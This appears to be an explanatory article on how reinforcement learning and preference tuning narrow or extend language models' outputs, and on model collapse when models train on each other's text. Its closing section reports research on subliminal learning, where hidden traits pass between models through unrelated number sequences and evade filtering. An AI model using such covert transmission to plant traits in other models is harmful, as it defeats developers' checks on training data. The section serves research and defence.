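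To extend what a model can solve, Cai and colleagues ran three rounds in which they found problems that the model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, gave it a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then resumed reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models and three mathematics tests, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. But the model copied the new methods from the teacher and then learned to use them through practice, so another source still has to produce the first example of a method that a model cannot reach by itself. Similarly, Yue and colleagues found that distillation from a stronger model raised the whole pass@k curve.

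Short training on familiar kinds of problem seems mostly to narrow the range of solutions a model produces. Longer training on varied problems seems able to extend what the model can solve, if it already has the component skills.

### Keeping unusual solutions alive

As training makes some solutions more probable, the model's output entropy usually falls and its samples become less varied. Sampling at a higher temperature restores some variety but not the lost solutions. When Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the original model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the original's.

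Developers can also slow the loss of entropy during training. Many algorithms stop rewarding an increase in a token's probability once it has grown by a set proportion in one update, often 20%. A token at 1% then gets no push beyond 1.2%, while a token at 90% can rise to 100%. The DAPO algorithm raises the limit for increases to 28%, which gives rare tokens a little more room. This change is not enough alone, because Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, including DAPO, and under all of them the trained model's pass@1 remained more than 40 points below the original model's pass@256.

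Novelty rewards address the problem more directly. Andre He and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write formal proofs and reduced the reward for correct proofs that it was already likely to produce. In the geometry example, that would give the symmetry argument a larger reward than the coordinate argument whenever both appeared in the same group. The verifier still has to check each proof first, because rewarding anything unusual would also reward mistakes, as with Le's filter for rare words.

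Evolutionary search keeps varied solutions in an archive outside the model. A language model writes a program, a verifier scores it, and the software shows some of the best programs to the model as starting points for new ones. If the archive keeps the best program of each kind, not just the best overall, an unusual program can stay there long enough for later attempts to improve it.

Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) maintained several separate populations of programs in this way. It found a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, as the "cap set" problem defines a line. The largest set known before had 496. DeepMind's later system AlphaEvolve (2025) found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 method requires. Neither search needed to change the language model's weights, so neither risked narrowing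 the model. But the discoveries stay in the archive, and a later model learns them only if someone adds them to its training text.

### Proofs that nobody had written

In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in mathematics. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes one of them, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating a standard approximation method is NP-hard, which most computer scientists take to mean that no fast algorithm can do it. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for years, told Aaronson that this one relied on a "completely new bizarre code". In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis. *The stochastic parrots have apparently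 proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the Lean proof is 17.4 million lines long.

These proofs were new, so the models could not have copied them whole from the training text, but many of their parts already existed. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes another of the October proofs, which greatly restricts where the Riemann zeta function can be zero, as mainly a way of making two existing methods work together. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his own favourite tricks in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". This reuse of existing methods resembles, on a far larger scale, the experiment with invented biographies, in which models learned to combine skills they already had.

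Leech and colleagues counted 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372 results, or 21%. Most of the results were general proofs, so the AI was not mainly disproving general claims by searching until it found an exception.

The proofs do not settle the argument about RLVR, because nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the models' skill came from reinforcement learning, pretraining or long computation on each problem. This uncertainty matters less for the supply of new knowledge. A correct proof that a model writes once in a thousand attempts is almost useless as a chatbot's answer, but a proof checker can pick it out. The model and the checker can therefore produce a new theorem together, even if training only made the model more likely to write proofs it could already produce.

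Discovering new results still costs money. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly value at $100 to $1,000. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, with almost ten failures for each result. If failures used as much computing as successes, each result cost about $1,000 to $11,000. OpenAI paid for this computing, and anyone can now copy the proofs for free.

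Copying them is also unusually safe. djbinder (2026) observes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that a theorem stays proved, so the rate of change u is zero and a faithful copy never becomes outdated. An understanding of the proofs is harder to copy. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote that hardly anyone had yet understood any of them, and Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI help. Aaronson expects mathematicians to do many new things with the ideas if they come to understand them.

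### How machine discoveries reach people

That had already happened with one earlier result. In 1946, Paul Erdős proposed a limit on how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026 by constructing sets with about n^(1+ε) such pairs, where ε was roughly 10⁻³⁸. Soon afterwards, the mathematician Will Sawin improved the construction to about n^1.014, as Aaronson (2026) reports in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*. The OpenAI model's construction barely exceeded Erdős's limit, but Sawin could build on it, like the individual refiners in Ehn and Laland's model.

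Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) studied more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a strong Go program to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning. The quality of play had changed little for decades, then rose markedly after the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. Players also made more moves that had not appeared in earlier games, and those new moves became better.

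Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs encouraged players to abandon traditional strategies and explore. Some of the improvement was probably copying, because a player who memorises the openings a program plays most often will score well when a similar program evaluates the moves. A move that is new to human games may also have been copied from a program. Either way, the programs' exploration added to what people knew and widened the range of what they tried. Go players can easily act as critical learners because they can test a borrowed idea in their next game.

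### Where checks are cheap

RLVR needs a great many verdicts, so it works best where a check is fast and automatic. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists correct answers, passed tests, valid proofs and simulator scores among the usable signals. Each leaves something unchecked, and for many questions no quick check exists:

| Task | Check | Speed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
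| Prove a theorem | Proof checker | Fast | A formal statement that differs from the intended one |
| Write a program | Unit tests | Fast | Faults that no test covers |
| Win at Go | The rules | Fast | Nothing within the game |
| Control a machine | Simulator | Fast | Differences between the simulation and the world |
| Name a current office-holder | An up-to-date official source | Fast, if someone maintains it | Changes since the last update |
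| Choose a medical treatment | Clinical trial | Often years | Rare or late effects |
| Judge a historical argument | Experts' reading | Slow | Errors the experts share |

People still have to read the statement that a proof checker has checked. The statement of the zeta function result is only nine lines long and uses a standard definition, so Leech and colleagues see little room for error. A statement that needs hundreds of new definitions would take people much more work.

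*SARL* (2026) calls the dependence on automatic checks a bottleneck, because many subjects have no agreed right answer. A medical trial produces one, but a model cannot run eight trials for every training question. Skill learned from automatic checks may still help with such questions, for instance by helping a model spot flawed arguments. But it can't supply a missing observation, such as a patient's recovery or the name of a newly elected pope. For questions without a usable check, developers commonly reward the answers that judges prefer.

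## Why preference tuning narrows what a model says

Many requests have no single right answer. A model asked for a metaphor about time could call it a river, a thief or a rubber band, and judges can only pick the one they like best. Preference tuning makes the kinds of answers they pick more likely. People usually prefer the tuned model's answers, but those answers also tend to be more alike.

### The objective and its solution

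Let p₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y, p(y) the probability after tuning, and r(y) the reward for that answer. RLHF trains the model to maximise

Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log(p(y) / p₀(y))

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the tuned model matches the starting model and grows as the two move apart. Developers subtract it because a reward model only approximates people's judgments, and a language model that moves too far from the starting model may produce text that earns a high reward but reads badly. β sets the weight of this penalty.

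The best possible tuned model gives each answer the probability

p*(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This follows because the objective equals β log Z minus β times the divergence of p from p*. Z does not depend on p, and a divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when p equals p*. DPO aims for the same solution.

Here is a made-up example with β = 0.25:

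| Metaphor for time | Starting probability | Reward | exp(r/β) | Tuned probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | 0.5 | 1 | 54.6 | 0.92 |
| Thief | 0.3 | 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.07 |
| Rubber band | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |

Two metaphors drawn from the starting model match 38% of the time. After tuning they match 85% of the time.

A model that always answered "river" would earn an average reward of 1 instead of 0.96. But its penalty would be larger, so it would score 0.83 on the full objective, compared with 0.85 for the solution in the table. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the solution gives a nonzero probability to every answer the starting model could produce. The rubber band answer therefore remains possible, but it appears only about once in 150 answers.

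A smaller β makes the narrowing stronger, and at β = 0.1, "river" gets 99.6%. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the narrowing to the average reward itself, which is always highest for a model that gives only the best answer, and says the penalty only limits this effect. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen et al., 2026) adds that a better training algorithm would not help, because under common settings the best solution is already concentrated on a few answers.

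### When the answers are equally good

If every answer has the same reward, the formula leaves the starting probabilities alone. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that tuning narrows the model even then, because judges favour familiar text. They call this typicality bias, and model it by adding the logarithm of the starting probability to an answer's true quality:

r(y) = q(y) + α log p₀(y)

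Putting this into the solution gives

p*(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(q(y)/β)

If the three metaphors are equally good and α = β, the exponent is 2, so tuning squares the starting probabilities, giving 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing by their sum gives 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. Lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.5 would have the same effect on a choice like this one.

The same bias can make a model less accurate. In the earlier example about the pope, if judges rewarded only familiarity and α = β, tuning would raise the probability of Francis from 70% to 91%. If judges instead checked the Vatican's announcement and gave Leo a reward of 1 and the other answers 0, then with β = 0.25 tuning would raise the probability of Leo from 20% to 93%.

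### Evidence that judges favour familiar text

Zhang and colleagues looked for typicality bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and found that the answer a base model considered more probable tended to be rated more helpful. Their estimates of α were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. An answer one standard deviation more familiar than its rival was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rated more helpful than an answer one standard deviation less familiar than its rival.

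In four other preference datasets, including one judged by GPT-4, the preferred answer was the more probable one 54% to 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Equally correct answers can still differ in quality, however. A well-organised answer may be both more probable and more helpful, and the check on the other four datasets did not control for quality. Some of the apparent bias could therefore be a preference for better answers.

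The estimates of α also can't go straight into the formula, because they apply to the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. They first have to be divided by the number of tokens in the answer, so for a 100-token answer, 0.57 becomes 0.0057. With β = 0.05, a value researchers have used, the exponent is then about 1.11, roughly equivalent to sampling at a temperature of 0.9. For a ten-token answer, the exponent is about 2.1. Typicality bias might therefore narrow short outputs such as metaphors a great deal, but essays only slightly.

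### Models before and after tuning

Companies seldom release the untuned versions of their chatbots, so most comparisons use open models. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues published an early comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. Summaries of the same post were much more alike, in both wording and meaning, after RLHF than after supervised fine-tuning alone. The researchers found no clear difference when models followed general instructions, possibly because their diversity measures suited short outputs.

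According to the formula, a larger β should preserve more variety. But when Kirk and colleagues increased β, both the variety and the quality of the summaries fell. The formula describes the result of perfect training, which real training may not reach, so developers cannot rely on the penalty to protect variety.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed versions of the open model Olmo 3 through each stage of tuning. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much these differed in meaning. The table shows the variety left after each stage, as a percentage of the base model's, averaged over 15 tasks:

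| Version of Olmo 3 | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | 93% |

Think was trained on about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other models, and lost most of its variety before any preference tuning. Instruct started from Think's fine-tuned weights and trained on examples from a wider range of sources, which restored some variety. DPO then removed much of what Instruct had regained, but little from Think, which had less variety left. Reinforcement learning alone preserved far more variety than either model's training did, although it can also narrow a model's solutions, as in the earlier geometry example.

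Poems from Tülu 3, another open model family, show a similar pattern. On Zhang and colleagues' scale, variety fell from 45% in the base model to 21% after supervised fine-tuning and 11% after DPO. Preference tuning halved the remaining variety, but about 70% of the total loss occurred during supervised fine-tuning.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, trace the narrowing even further back, to pretraining. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 on about a thousand examples, including 30 metaphors that showed the format but avoided the five test topics. The model still favoured one image for most of those topics. They then added one metaphor comparing time to a sandwich. The model never used it and still called time a river in 48% of its metaphors. Its answers changed only when the training examples included five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor.

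Base models also favoured particular comparisons when the prompt resembled a chatbot's reply. Given a plain opening, Llama's base model compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. When Fortier and colleagues put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same opening, it compared time to a river in 87% of completions. Base models from two other developers compared time to a thief in 85% and 76% of completions, which suggests one reason different companies' models can sound alike.

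Preference tuning is therefore only one cause of the narrowing, and often not the largest. Narrowing that arises in pretraining may originally come from other chatbots, because recent web text contains their answers. Fortier and colleagues suggest this might be why one of the base models, Qwen3, needed less prompting to converge on its most frequent answers.

### Different words, similar ideas

A tuned model can vary its wording while repeating its ideas. In story writing, the score for varied wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Olmo 3 Think, but the score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. By another measure, 16 stories from the base model amounted to about seven distinct ones, and 16 from the tuned model to fewer than three.

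In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model was asked several times for a story beginning "Without a goodbye," and it kept writing about a woman called Elara who vanishes and leaves her partner staring at a cold bed. One version has an untouched coffee machine and another has a note on the fridge. A program that counts repeated phrases would rate the three texts as fairly different.

Variety also differs from calibration, which means giving each answer as often as it should occur. If 60% of people would answer yes to a survey question, a calibrated model standing in for them answers yes 60% of the time. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) notes that pretrained models are often well calibrated but RLHF can undo this. *SimpleStrat* opens with a chatbot that played rock in 99 of 100 games of rock paper scissors. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*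 (2026) reports that tuned models gave the same option more than 94% of the time when a prompt called for an even spread over several options.

Not every tuned model varies too little. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compared how often two answers to the same question matched in models and in people. On three large surveys, three of the four models typically gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. On programming problems, the models' solutions ranged from less alike than human programmers' to considerably more alike. The match rate doesn't show which answer a model favors, so a model that says yes 70% of the time and no 30% has the same rate as one that does the reverse.

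### How much of the lost variety was error

If a base model gives 16 different answers to an arithmetic question, at least 15 of them are wrong. Losing the wrong answers is an improvement, and some researchers have argued that much of the narrowing from preference tuning is of this kind.

Karouzos and colleagues tested the idea by measuring variety again among correct answers only. If tuning merely removed errors, correct answers should have stayed as varied as before. The share of the loss that remained among correct answers depended on the task:

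| Task | Share of the loss that was real narrowing |
|---|---|
| Short programs (HumanEval) | under 10% |
| Basic Python problems (MBPP) | 38% |
| School mathematics | 57–64% |
| Following format instructions (IFEval) | 83% |

The programming figures, which come from a general measure of similarity in meaning, probably understate the narrowing. When the researchers compared the structure of correct programs, the tuned model's were noticeably more alike than the base model's.

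Answers to open-ended tasks can't be sorted into right and wrong, but the quality gains from tuning were large. An AI judge preferred stories from the two fully tuned models to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Karouzos and colleagues also cite work by Shypula and colleagues, who found that preference-tuned models gave a wider range of answers than other models when poor answers were excluded. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* found that narrowing can be useful, since tuned models more often write efficient code, but harmful when people want a range of opinions.

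Even narrowing among correct answers makes it less useful to sample a model several times and take the most common answer. Two versions of Olmo 3 each got about 49% of algebra problems right in one attempt. The one with twice as much variety among its correct answers gained 15 percentage points from a vote over 16 attempts, and the other gained 7. On questions about popular misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate, because the most common answer was often the misconception.

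### Ways to restore variety

The simplest remedy is to change the prompt. Zhang and colleagues ask the model for five answers with a probability for each, a method they call verbalized sampling. A tuned model tends to give its most typical joke when asked for one, but when asked for five with probabilities, its typical reply is a varied list. In creative writing, this method made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied.

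Much of that gain can come from asking for several answers at once. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), people rated pairs of jokes at 1.83 with ordinary prompts, 2.93 when the model wrote a list and 3.01 when it added probabilities. Adding probabilities made more difference for poems and stories. The basic method somewhat lowered writing quality, mainly in smaller models, and it takes more computing time for a user who needs only one answer.

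The stated probabilities are also a poor guide to the truth, because they tend to reflect how often each answer appears in training text. When a model listed US states this way, its probabilities closely matched how often each state appeared in a large collection of web text.

Raising the temperature is just as easy, but it often isn't enough. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, the model's favourite option sometimes led by more than 14 units in raw score, or odds of more than a million to one. At a temperature of 2, a 14-unit lead still gives odds of about 1,100 to one. A higher temperature also makes mistakes more likely. Switching off Olmo 3 Think's written reasoning restored almost no variety and cut accuracy by 8% to 32% on the tasks with checkable answers.

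Developers can instead change what tuning rewards. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) generates a pool of answers to each prompt and trains the model to prefer a rare good answer to a common poor one. The resulting models wrote stories that were 74.6% more varied than those from models with standard tuning, and judges liked the results about as much. The method depends on a reward model that scores unusual good answers higher than unusual bad ones.

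*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each reward by the answer's current probability. Without a penalty, this makes answers appear in proportion to their rewards. The river and thief metaphors would appear 67% and 33% of the time, instead of 92% and 7%. But the average reward would fall from 0.96 to 0.83, because the model would give the second-best answer more often.

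GX-Chen et al. rescale the rewards so that all highly rewarded answers keep a substantial probability, and report gains in variety and performance. The typicality formula shows how this could work. If α equals −β, the exponent is zero, so equally good answers become equally likely however rare they were at first. Any mistake that the reward model scores highly would become more likely in the same way.

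Fresh data can correct a model whose answers vary too little or too much. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned their four models on people's survey answers, and with enough answers, every model repeated itself about as often as people do. This method aims for human levels of variety rather than the maximum, but it requires surveying people first.

### When tuned output trains the next model

Preference tuning made the rubber band metaphor rare, and sampling can remove it entirely. If a developer collects 100 metaphors about time from the starting model, at least one will almost certainly mention a rubber band, but if they come from the tuned model, there is a 51% chance that none will. The next model trained on that sample may then never learn the metaphor.

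Each further round of tuning narrows the model's output more. This example assumes that α = β and that every model copies its predecessor perfectly before tuning. If judges' sense of what is familiar never changes, the exponent on the original probabilities goes from 2 to 3 to 4, and "river" reaches 87% after three rounds. If judges get used to each new model's writing, the exponent goes from 2 to 4 to 8, and "river" reaches 98% after three rounds.

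Olmo 3 Think lost most of its variety by learning from two teacher models, which shows that a model can inherit a narrow range from others. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports similar narrowing in models adapted to a new subject with model-made labels, although the labels greatly reduced the loss of performance on that subject.

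Narrow training data can also make the next model less capable. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each write 1,000 competition mathematics questions, used another model to solve them, and fine-tuned three small models on the results. Fine-tuning on questions written in response to ordinary prompts lowered the small models' average accuracy from 32.8% to 30.6%. Accuracy rose to 36.1% when the generators instead wrote several questions at a time with probabilities. The number of questions and the model that solved them were the same in both cases, so the choice of prompt determined whether the synthetic data helped.

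## What happens when several models train on each other's outputs

A lineage that trains only on its own output cannot recover what it loses. But a developer's web crawler collects text from many chatbots, which were first trained on somewhat different data. A model may therefore learn something from another model's output that was missing from its own original data. It may also pick up the other model's mistakes, and the models may become more alike.

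### How private knowledge reaches other models

Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, studied developers who each train a model on real data, some of it public and shared by all of them, and some private to each. The models then write text for a single public pool, and each developer retrains on a mixture of its original data and the pool.

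Vu and colleagues analysed this process with linear regression. A simplified version without random noise shows how private knowledge spreads. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points. Developer A has private data on the drug and developer B has none, so A's model starts with an estimate of 10 and B's with 0. Both models write about the drug equally often. In each round, A's model learns half from its own data and half from the pool, while B's model has only the pool:

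| Round | A's model | B's model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 9.2 | 8.4 |
| 10 | 9.8 | 9.6 |

A's model gets worse at first because the pool includes B's uninformed answers, but both models end up close to the truth. Vu and colleagues prove that errors caused by missing data can disappear from every model in this way, even if every model starts with gaps in its data.

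Where both developers have data, their models move toward a common average. Suppose 10% of patients in A's data have some condition, and 30% in B's. If each model learns half from the pool, their estimates move to 15% and 25% and stay there. This is an improvement if both datasets measure the same population with independent chance errors, since the expected squared error falls by about three eighths. But if A's patients differ from B's, each model is wrong about its own developer's patients. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, allow for such differences and find that training on each other's output makes models more alike, and that how much depends on which models learn from which.

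Vu and colleagues tested the idea on small language models. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.2, with a billion parameters, on science questions and another on school mathematics problems, and gave both copies the same collection of books as public data. The table shows each model's loss, which is the logarithm of its perplexity, before and after 15 rounds of retraining:

| Model and test | Before | Original data only | Half original, half pool | Pool only |
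|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science model on science | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Maths model on maths | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Science model on maths | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Maths model on science | 3.7 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

With the half-and-half mixture, each model improved on the other's subject and stayed almost as good at its own. The science model's perplexity on mathematics fell from about 7.4 to 4.1, although its developer never had the mathematics dataset. When the models trained only on the pool, they still learned from each other but got worse at their own subjects. Adding a third model, trained on reasoning questions, did not change the pattern. With the half-and-half mixture, all three improved on both of the others' subjects.

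The experiment made specialist knowledge unusually easy to share, because each model wrote its part of the pool by completing prompts from its own private dataset. Half the pool was therefore about science and half about mathematics. On the web, a model's specialist knowledge spreads only if users ask for it and publish the answers.

The models' answers also became more alike. With the pool, the similarity of their numerical representations of meaning (where 1 means they point in the same direction) rose from 0.73 to 0.88 on science prompts and from 0.88 to 0.93 on mathematics. Without the pool, it fell on both. Some of this increase may be harmless, since models that have learned the right answer will give similar answers. On the shared books, similarity rose from 0.50 to 0.64 with the pool and to 0.59 without it, so most of that increase came from training on the same public data.

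### Splitting one corpus among several models

In that experiment, each extra developer brought extra data. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, instead kept the total amount of human text fixed and varied how many models shared it. They divided about 800,000 tokens of Wikipedia text equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of OPT-125m and fine-tuned each copy on its share. Each model then wrote continuations of its own passages. Hodel and West shuffled all the continuations, divided them equally among the models and retrained the models on them, for ten rounds. They measured the models' average perplexity on held-out human text and repeated the experiment with GPT-2.

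A single model had the lowest average perplexity over the first three rounds with OPT and over the first two with GPT-2. Over all ten rounds, four models had the lowest average in both families. When Hodel and West extended the OPT experiment to 20 rounds, the best number of models continued to rise.

Splitting the text makes the models worse at first because each sees less of it. With 16 models, each gets about 50,000 tokens. A word that appears four times in the corpus reaches fewer than four of the 16 models on average, and the others can learn it only if one of those models writes it. The group of 16 therefore started with high perplexity, but it improved over the rounds while the single model got much worse.

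Hodel and West suggest that further training helps a model only if the new text is closer to the truth than the model already is. A model's own output rarely is, because it contains what the model already produces plus some errors. Another model's output may contain something it lacks. Splitting the text among several models also means that each trains on less of it per round, which helps once the text has become poor. A developer with a single model could get this second benefit by training it on less synthetic text. In separate tests, however, the amount of training data did not fully explain the differences between the groups.

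Pairing OPT with GPT-2 is a better test of whether the models' differences matter. With the same fine-tuning text, the mixed pair had lower perplexity than two copies of OPT or two copies of GPT-2. But the two models had also been pretrained on different data, so each could add information that the other lacked. In another comparison, two models that started with different parts of the Wikipedia text did better than two that started with the same part. The first pair had twice as much human text between them, so the result doesn't show that differences between the models help on their own.

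Splitting was more useful with larger models. At about 350 million parameters, a single model collapsed more severely, and the best number of models over ten rounds rose from 4 to 16, the most that Hodel and West tried. More text had a less consistent effect, raising the best number for the larger OPT model over shorter periods but lowering it for GPT-2.

Replacing 10% of the synthetic text with original Wikipedia text in every round helped the single model most and narrowed the gap between the groups. The best number of models still grew over time in almost the same way. This setup was still harsher than the accumulation described earlier, because it discarded the rest of the old training text.

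Several models may also count as fewer if one of them writes most of the text. Hodel and West measure the effective number of models with

D = exp(−Σ wₘ log wₘ)

where wₘ is model m's share. In their experiments all shares were equal, so D was simply the number of models. Vu and colleagues cite a market estimate for January 2025 that gave ChatGPT 340 million monthly users, Gemini 80 million, Copilot 11 million and Claude 2 million. If each chatbot's share of the text matched its share of those users, D would be only about 1.9. The market has changed since then, but a count of companies can still greatly overstate the diversity of what their models write.

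### Which links lead to collapse

Models don't all learn from each other equally. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents a population as a network with an arrow from each source of training data to each model that learns from it. A source is stable if it never retrains, as with a supply of real data or a model that its developer has frozen.

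They prove that, for a broad class of statistical models, the arrows determine which models collapse. A group of models collapses if its members retrain on each other's output and no chain of arrows reaches the group from a stable source. Any model that learns from such a group, directly or through other models, collapses too. All other models avoid collapse, including some that never train on real data directly.

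A model can collapse even if most of its training data is real. Suppose three models train only on each other's outputs, and a fourth trains on 90% real data and 10% output from one of the three. The fourth model inherits only a tenth of the group's error, but that error grows without limit, so the fourth model's error does too.

Collapse can take a long time. Wu and colleagues define it as error that grows without limit relative to that of a model trained on the same amount of real data. Suppose the closed group's squared error grows each round by an amount equal to the total squared error of a model trained on real data. The fourth model's squared error then grows by a hundredth of that amount each round, so it would take about 100 rounds to double.

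Adding one training link between two models can change the outcome for a whole population. In one example, four models train on the output of a frozen model. Some of the four also train on each other's output, and one also uses real data. In simulations, every model's squared error stayed below five times the benchmark over 50 rounds. The researchers then let the frozen model retrain on the output of a student that had learned only from it. Those two models now formed a closed loop, and all five collapsed, with the largest error exceeding 80 times the benchmark. Image generators trained on handwritten digits and small photographs showed a similar contrast, although the theorem does not cover them.

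A developer could therefore protect a population by keeping an old model frozen, but only if the correct answers don't change, as the theorem assumes. Like the outdated answer key described earlier, a model frozen in March 2025 could keep the others stable but wrong, still naming Francis as pope after his death that April.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation is the most direct link between two models, and it can transmit more than the developer intends. In the owl experiment on subliminal learning mentioned earlier, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, the preference passed from one model to the other through sequences of numbers.

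A shared starting model helps explain this. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the starting model's by a small change Δ. On input x, this changes the teacher's output by approximately J(x)Δ, where J(x) describes how the output responds to the weights. If a student with the original weights takes a small training step to match that output, its weights move in the direction J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ. The inner product of that direction with Δ is

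|J(x)Δ|²

which is never negative. Whatever the input is about, the step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher's change, and usually moves it closer. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so this argument gives no such guarantee.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that most of the effect in two larger models came from a single vector, a fixed shift in the model's internal activity. The student learned a shift in nearly the same direction as the teacher's. Removing what the student had learned along that direction eliminated more than half of the preference it had acquired. Vectors from one model did not reliably help that model predict another model's number sequences, which they took to explain why the trait does not pass between different models.

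Later evidence shows that it sometimes does. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained students on number sequences from teachers that preferred a particular animal, using two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from unbiased teachers:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
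|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

The rise is the increase, in percentage points, in the probability that the student names the teacher's favourite animal. In transfers between Pythia and OLMo, more than three times as many students exceeded every control as chance would plausibly produce. So traits can pass between model families through numbers alone, but the effect is usually small. The strongest transfers between different models often followed long training that also made the Pythia students worse at predicting ordinary text.

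Transfer between different models was more consistent when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. With this method, a preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs from different families with compatible vocabularies. This is easier to explain, because those probabilities include the ones for animal names. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the training signal, the transfer from a small Pythia model to a larger one almost disappeared. Scraped web text doesn't include a teacher's probabilities, so this route matters mainly for deliberate distillation. Tang and colleagues also cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered ordinary prose, which can carry more meaning than numbers.

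Researchers also disagree about whether the effect depends on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights, and Blank and colleagues found it only with such methods. But Tang and colleagues also produced it by training all of a Pythia model's weights.

This kind of transmission is hard to filter, because a verifier that checks whether each number sequence follows the instructions would accept the teacher's data. One possible defence is to exclude from training the rare positions where teachers with different traits would write different tokens. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that this removes most of the transfer, but a developer needs some idea of which traits to compare.

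### Does diversity protect a population?

The experiments by Hodel and West show that a group of models can lose accuracy more slowly than a single model. This benefit must come from how neural networks learn and generate text, or from what was already in the models when the experiments began, rather than from a reduction in drift. For models that only count words, dividing a fixed corpus among them leaves the rate of loss almost unchanged. Suppose "scrimshaw" appears once in the corpus. One model learns the word and writes as much text as it read. The chance that "scrimshaw" is missing from that text is still about 37%, and no other model can supply it.

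A group of models drifts more slowly than a single lineage if each model writes as much as that lineage would, because the group produces more text in total. In the example with people's heights, ten models that train on a shared pool accumulate squared error at a tenth of the usual rate. The error still grows without limit if they receive no real data.

Keeping the models apart preserves variety in another way. In the earlier example about the pope, a lineage without fresh data has a 70% chance of settling on Francis and a 20% chance of settling on Leo. If ten such lineages never exchange text, there is an 89% chance that at least one settles on Leo. If they train on a shared pool instead, they all eventually settle on the same answer, and that answer still has a 20% chance of being Leo.

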